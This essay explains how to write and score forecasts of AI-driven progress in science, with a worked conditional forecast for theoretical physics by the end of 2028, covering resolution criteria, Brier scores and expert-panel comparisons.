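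The sceptics are right about clinical trials for at least the next several years, and probably right about colliders. Their case is weaker for small experiments that robots can run by the thousand, where Ginkgo's laboratory has already made $r$ large for one narrow problem. Institutions can also change. Epoch gives the example of mRNA vaccines, which manufacturers can update every year without restarting the approval process. If discovery became very fast, there would be strong pressure from patients and financial interests to shorten the steps that follow it. We can't predict the date of such a change from a trend line, so it belongs in a separate scenario.

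### More papers or more understanding

A different objection applies even if every step gets faster. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in *Could AI slow science?* (2025) that research output has grown without a matching rise in scientific progress. The number of papers published each year grew about 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, while progress, by the measures available, stayed level or slowed. If the limit is how quickly a field can absorb and test new ideas, more papers will worsen the bottleneck. They also worry that accurate predictions can keep a bad theory alive. Ancient astronomers, for example, predicted the planets' positions quite well by adding circles upon circles to a model with the Earth at the centre.

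Some evidence fits this. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied 41 million papers in the natural sciences and found that scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't. But AI research covered a range of topics about 5% narrower and involved 22% less engagement between scientists. Ambitious scientists may be more likely both to use AI and to publish a lot, so the tools may not account for all of the threefold difference. The narrowing is harder to explain that way. AI works best where there is plenty of data, so it may be drawing scientists towards questions that already have it. Most of the period studied predates capable LLMs, which are now spreading quickly. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists an October 2026 finding that 17% of biology preprints acknowledge using an LLM, nearly as many as acknowledge specialised tools such as AlphaFold.

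The reply is that paper counts were always a poor measure of progress, and that AI's results are also visible elsewhere. It has made weather forecasts more accurate and, in six months, solved a third of the best-known open problems in mathematics. Agents could also take on work that scientists rarely get credit for, such as repeating the analyses of old experiments and looking for errors in published data. A prediction can also be useful without an explanation, just as a farmer can use a rain forecast without knowing why it will rain.

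That reply works better for forecasting rain than for physics, where the explanation is often the goal. It also barely addresses fields where results are slow to check, and where a large number of plausible papers could take years to sort out. A forecaster can avoid part of the problem by choosing an outcome that extra papers can't inflate, such as the error in a five-day hurricane track, the share of drug candidates that pass phase 2 trials, or the number of predicted materials that an independent laboratory manages to make.

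## Writing the forecast down

A stranger should be able to decide, years later, whether a forecast came true. In late summer 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) how likely AI was to "solve or substantially assist in solving" one of the Millennium Prize problems. According to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), 277 experts put the chance at 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040.

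About a year later, as Chandra and colleagues mention, AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. The Riemann hypothesis followed in November. The 10% forecast looks badly wrong if the question is about a proof, but if it is about the prize, the answer for 2027 will be no. Many of the panel's pessimists had pointed out that nobody can receive the prize until at least two years after publishing a solution, which made 2027 almost impossible whatever AI could do.

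### Resolution criteria

Resolution criteria are the rules for deciding whether a forecast came true. They should specify the event, the deadline, who judges the outcome, what evidence they use, and what happens if that evidence never appears. Usually the forecast should then be void, because a test that nobody ran doesn't show that the model failed.

Small changes in a question's wording can matter as much as forecasters' views about AI. The LEAP respondents disagreed about what "substantially assist" meant. Optimists tended to count any meaningful speed-up of human work, while one respondent noted that the rules required a contribution "likely not producible without AI". In about November 2025, a page by isinlor (2020) on the forecasting site Metaculus showed a median forecast of September 2031 for someone solving the next Millennium problem, and June 2035 for an AI solving one independently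 and getting the proof into a peer-reviewed journal. Alpöge guided Claude through much of the Riemann proof, so even that proof might not count as independent.

A measure can also become unreliable before the forecast's deadline. LEAP's experts expected the share of physics papers that are "AI-engaged" to rise from 3% in 2022 to about 30% in 2030. One sceptic of high forecasts expected AI to become so ordinary that abstracts would no longer mention it, just as they don't mention computers. A low share in 2030 could then mean either that few physicists use AI or that its use is too common to mention.

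The easiest way to check a forecast's wording is to invent a few borderline cases and ask two people to judge them separately. If they disagree, the wording needs more work. The check matters most on sites where people bet on the outcome. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) includes the complaint that people game the criteria in prediction markets.

### Keeping the condition separate

A forecast that begins "if scaling continues" needs criteria for deciding whether scaling has continued. In a good example of a conditional question, METR (2025) asked eight experts and ten superforecasters how likely progress was to become more than three times as fast if AI matched top human researchers on various AI research tasks by 2027. METR explained that at this pace, each year would bring as much improvement as the previous three. It asked separately how society would change if progress sped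 up that much.

A conditional forecast cannot be scored if its condition fails. Forecasters should therefore also publish the probability of the condition and the probability that both the condition and the outcome occur, which readers can score either way.

Forecasters can now also get a cheap second opinion from AI. Alexander reports that specialised AI forecasters equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, but lists conditional questions among the areas where they are still unproven.

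### Scoring

The Brier score is the average squared error of a set of probabilities:

$$B = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability given to event $i$, and $o_i$ is 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0, and someone who says 50% every time scores 0.25. The resolution rule alone can change the score of the LEAP experts' 10% for 2027 from $(0.1-1)^2 = 0.81$ if a proof is enough to $(0.1-0)^2 = 0.01$ if the prize itself must be awarded.

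The Brier score, where lower is better, rewards honesty. Someone who believes an event is 60% likely and says so can expect a score of $0.6 \times 0.4^2 + 0.4 \times 0.6^2 = 0.24$. If they say 100% instead, they can expect 0.40.

It takes many questions to tell a good forecaster from a lucky one. Distinguishing events that are 70% likely from events that are 60% likely takes about 90 of them, if we want the gap to be twice the standard error. We therefore can't learn much about a forecaster from three forecasts about physics, especially if all three depend on the same condition.

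For a quantity such as a test score, a range is more useful than a single value. A 90% range should contain the outcome nine times out of ten. A forecaster could achieve that with uselessly wide ranges, so the usual score for a 90% range is its width plus 20 times the distance by which the outcome falls outside it, and lower scores are better. If the outcome is 70%, a range of 25% to 90% scores 65, while a range of 55% to 65% scores $10 + 20 \times 5 = 110$.

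### A worked forecast for the end of 2028

The probabilities below are illustrative. Another forecaster could reasonably choose different ones, but should be able to say which step they disagree with.

The condition has to be something outsiders can observe. Training compute would be the obvious choice, but companies have mostly stopped publishing it, so the total stock of AI chips is better. The condition has two parts, both with a deadline of June 30, 2028, so that the extra chips have time to affect the models of that autumn:

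- Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI chips equal at least 100 million H100s.
- No law, government order or agreement has stopped OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind from training more capable models for six months or longer.

Going from 20 million H100s at the end of 2025 to 100 million requires growth of 1.9 times a year, which is slower than the recent rate of 2.3. Even if capital spending levelled off after 2027, as Wall Street expects, a rough calculation gives about 140 million. In *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, 80,000 Hours also expects all the main drivers of progress to continue until at least 2028. A financial crash or a war over Taiwan could still keep the total below 100 million, so the first part of the forecast gets 95%.

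The second part gets 85%. This estimate is less certain than the first because it depends on whether governments or labs will impose a limit, which is a political question. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) reviews a well-known forecast, *What 2026 Looks Like*, and finds that its technical predictions mostly held up, while its political ones mostly didn't. Multiplying the two probabilities gives 81%, or about 80%.

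#### Solving nearly all new calculations

*By December 31, 2028, the best publicly available AI agent gets at least 95 of 100 new theoretical physics problems right, on one attempt each.*

At least 20 physicists from different specialties write the problems. Each problem should take a specialist about a day and have an unpublished numerical answer. The writers may not discard problems for being solvable by AI. The agent can search the web and run code for eight hours. Two independent specialists review every disputed answer, and the organisers replace any faulty problem. If nobody runs such a test, the forecast question is void. That could easily happen, because Raju told Kagan-Kans that there would be no second version of *TheoPhysEval*.

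GPT-6 Astra already solves 49 out of 50, so there is hardly any trend left to extend, but it might still not pass. An agent with a true success rate of 98% has a 98% chance of getting at least 95 out of 100 right. That chance falls to 62% if the true rate is 95%, and to 6% if it is 90%. Updating a uniform prior over Astra's true rate on its 49 out of 50 gives it about a 75% chance of passing today.

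Two more years of progress should remove most of the remaining failures, which raises the probability, but the physicists will know how good the models are and may unintentionally write harder problems. The probability is 95% if the condition holds. It is still 85% if the condition fails, because the models need to improve only slightly.

#### Completing a project from a one-line goal

*By December 31, 2028, an AI agent turns at least 20 of 40 one-line goals in theoretical physics into publishable papers, with no further help.*

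Physicists choose the goals, and the agent has a week for each. Referees read its papers mixed with comparable human papers, without knowing which are which. A paper counts if two referees recommend publication with at most minor changes and a third specialist finds no fatal error within a month. The organisers must start early enough to finish by the deadline.

The nearest trend is the pass rate on *FrontierPhysics*, where the best model scored 27.4% in autumn 2026, or odds of 0.377. The central estimate is that the odds triple each year. The odds on the MATH benchmark grew sixfold a year, but *FrontierPhysics* has too short a record to justify assuming the fastest rate. Tripling each year would bring the odds to 3.4 after two years, which is a pass rate of 77%.

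The one-line version should be harder. *FrontierPhysics* gives agents a short brief, and its tasks come from projects that had already worked. On the other hand, its pass mark may be stricter than some referees. Dividing the odds by four is a guess at the net effect. Judgements of this kind have tended to underestimate AI, typically by a factor of 1.7 in the odds, so the calculation puts that much back:

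$$0.377 \times 3^2 \times \frac{1}{4} \times 1.7 = 1.44$$

The central forecast is therefore that the agent succeeds on 59% of the goals. The low end of the range is 24%, if the odds only double each year and the one-line version is twice as hard as assumed. The high end is 92%, if the odds grow sixfold each year and the one-line version is half as hard as assumed.

Treating 24% to 92% as a 90% range on the log-odds scale gives roughly a two-in-three chance of reaching 20 papers, so the forecast is 65% if the condition holds. If it fails, there might be only one year's worth of growth instead of two, which would lower the central success rate to 32% and the chance of reaching 20 papers to about 25%. The failure could also be milder, so 30% is a reasonable estimate if the condition fails.

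Current experience is a reason not to make the forecast higher. Schwartz's account of his project with Claude, which Anthropic published, describes the model as fast and capable but sloppy enough that he needed his own expertise to check its work. Later models, however, are much better.

#### Choosing the problem

*By December 31, 2028, at least four of seven leading physicists agree in writing that an AI agent has made a major advance on a problem it chose itself.*

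The forecaster names the seven panel members now, along with replacements. None may have even a small financial tie to an AI company, such as the free high-tier subscription that Karch gets from OpenAI. The company must show the panel the full record of the agent's work. The agent's instructions may name a field, such as quantum gravity, but not a particular problem.

There is no trend line here at all, so the estimate breaks the event into three parts:

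- AI does most of the work on a major advance in theoretical physics by mid-2028: 35%.
- An agent, not a person, chose the problem: 60%.
- Four of the seven accept both points by the end of the year: 70%.

The product is 15%. Multiplying guesses like these tends to give answers that are too low, because a forecaster can always add another step with a probability below 100%. The record in mathematics suggests 10% to 30% for achievements with no partial scores leading up to them. The 15% is in the lower half of that range because the panel has so little time to recognise the advance. If the condition fails, the probability is 5%.

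Each combined figure uses the formula for $P(A)$ with an 80% chance that the condition holds. The figure for the papers, for example, is $0.65 \times 0.8 + 0.30 \times 0.2 = 0.58$.

| Illustrative forecast | If the condition holds | If it fails | Chance the condition holds | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 of 100 new calculations | 95% | 85% | 80% | 93% |
| 20 of 40 papers from one-line goals | 65% | 30% | 80% | 58% |
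| Major advance on a problem the AI chose | 15% | 5% | 80% | 13% |

The condition matters least for the calculations, because today's models are nearly good enough. It matters most for the papers, where models still need to improve a lot, which seems achievable in two years.

### What other people expect

No panel seems to have answered these exact questions, so the comparison has to be indirect. Jared Kaplan has come closest to answering them. The abstract for his June 2024 CERN talk, *Human Level AI by 2030?* (Kaplan, 2024), called it plausible that AI would be better than humans at theoretical physics research by the end of the decade. In January 2026, *Is Particle Physics Dead, Dying, or Just Hard?* (Wolchover, 2026) quoted him as giving a 50% chance that AI would mostly replace theoretical physicists within two or three years. He said AI would by then be writing papers as good as those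 of Edward Witten or Nima Arkani-Hamed "pretty autonomously".

Witten is famous for choosing good problems, so Kaplan's 50% implies a much higher figure for the third question than 13%. The panel and its deadline explain part of the gap, but most of it is a real disagreement about how soon agents will develop judgement.

Kaplan knows more about unreleased models than almost anyone, and he used to be a theoretical physicist. But he also co-founded Anthropic, which benefits if investors believe him. The physics blog post *The Timeline for Replacing Theorists Is Not Technological* (2026) raised the question of whether he believed his forecast or was hyping his company, and left the question open. The same caution applies to the chief executives. 80,000 Hours quotes Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind as saying in June 2026 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) was "only a few years" away.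 In autumn 2024, he had said it could come in as little as ten years.

Cari Cesarotti, a postdoctoral researcher at CERN, told Wolchover she was sceptical of Kaplan's forecast because she had noticed the mistakes chatbots make and how heavily students rely on them. She has no AI company to promote, but she also has a stake because she is looking for a permanent job in the field.

Expert panels expect much slower progress. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that in spring 2026 the median LEAP expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the chance of it happening by 2039 was 25%, and by 2050 it was 50%. The overall chance by 2039 is therefore roughly 20% (80% × 25%). Superforecasters were only slightly more optimistic. Surveys of AI researchers give similar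 results. In late 2023, 2,778 researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047.

LEAP's definition of AGI requires AI to do nearly every desk job at no more than five times the cost of a person, which is far harder than writing physics papers. Even so, people who don't expect AGI until mid-century would probably give the second and third questions probabilities below 58% and 13%.

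The panel's short-term forecasts seem too low, which is a reason not to move all the way towards its views. LEAP asked experts for the longest 80% time horizon any model would reach by the end of 2026, and the median answer was 3.4 hours. METR measured 3.1 hours on May 8, before the survey had closed. Prediction platforms were no better on mathematics. On the market *In what year will artificial intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem?*, the probability for 2025 to 2029 combined was at one point only 31%.

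People who expect fast progress have also underestimated it. In August 2025 the 80,000 Hours author, who thinks AGI more likely than not by 2035, predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026. By September the leading model had nearly solved the benchmark's hardest tier. So the panels' forecasts are a reason to doubt the 58%, but their record is too poor to justify cutting it by much.

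### Mistakes that spoil forecasts

Most of these mistakes are easy to spot in someone else's forecast. It helps to check for them before the outcome is known, while they are still easy to fix.

| Mistake | How it shows |
|---|---|
| Quoting a conditional probability as a prediction | After a miss, the forecaster replies that the trend didn't continue |
| Starting from an old or faulty score | A model reaches the forecast level within weeks |
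| Using words instead of a probability | Every outcome seems to fit |
| Confusing a share of people with a probability | The criteria mention what a panel will say, but not what AI will do |
| Giving ranges that are too narrow | More than one outcome in ten falls outside the 90% ranges |
| Counting the same gain twice | The method gives too much progress when applied to past years |
| Letting the date roll forward | The event is always three years away |

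Careful people also make vague forecasts. On a 2025 Epoch AI podcast, Edelman said she "would not be that surprised" if AI solved the Riemann hypothesis within five years. She was more right than most forecasters, but she gave no probability, so nobody can score her prediction.

When the Forecasting Research Institute launched LEAP in November 2025, it mistakenly reported a predicted share as a probability. It said that experts saw a 23% chance of a "rapid progress" scenario by 2030, but the question had asked them to predict what share of the panel would choose that scenario. Someone could be certain that rapid progress won't happen and still expect 23% of the panel to say that it did. The institute corrected its report after readers pointed this out.

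### When to revise

A forecaster should decide in advance what would change the numbers, because it is easy to explain away bad news once it arrives. For this forecast, five indicators deserve attention:

- **The best *FrontierPhysics* score in autumn 2027.** The central path gives 53%. A score below 43% would mean that the odds had less than doubled, and the 58% should come down. A score above 69% would mean more than sixfold growth, and it should go up.
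- **The stock of AI chips at the end of 2027.** If Epoch's estimate is below about 72 million H100s, growth is too slow to reach 100 million by mid-2028 without speeding up.
- **A binding limit on training.** A draft law or a pledge by one company should barely move the forecast. A rule with a start date and a way to enforce it should lower the 80% immediately.
- **A new training method.** If something comparable to reasoning models appears, the forecaster should refit the growth rate instead of waiting for the average to catch up.
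- **Specialists working on a question that an agent proposed.** This would be the first real evidence about the third question.

Bayes' rule gives a rough size for the last revision. Suppose specialists are three times as likely to take up such a question by the end of 2027 if the major advance is coming as they are if it isn't. If they do take one up by then, the odds on the third question would rise from 0.15 to 0.45, and its probability from 13% to 31%.

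Every revision should carry a date and leave the old numbers in place. Otherwise the forecaster could move to 99% in December 2028, when the answer is obvious, and claim to have known all along. Scoring the probabilities given in December 2026 separately from later ones prevents this.
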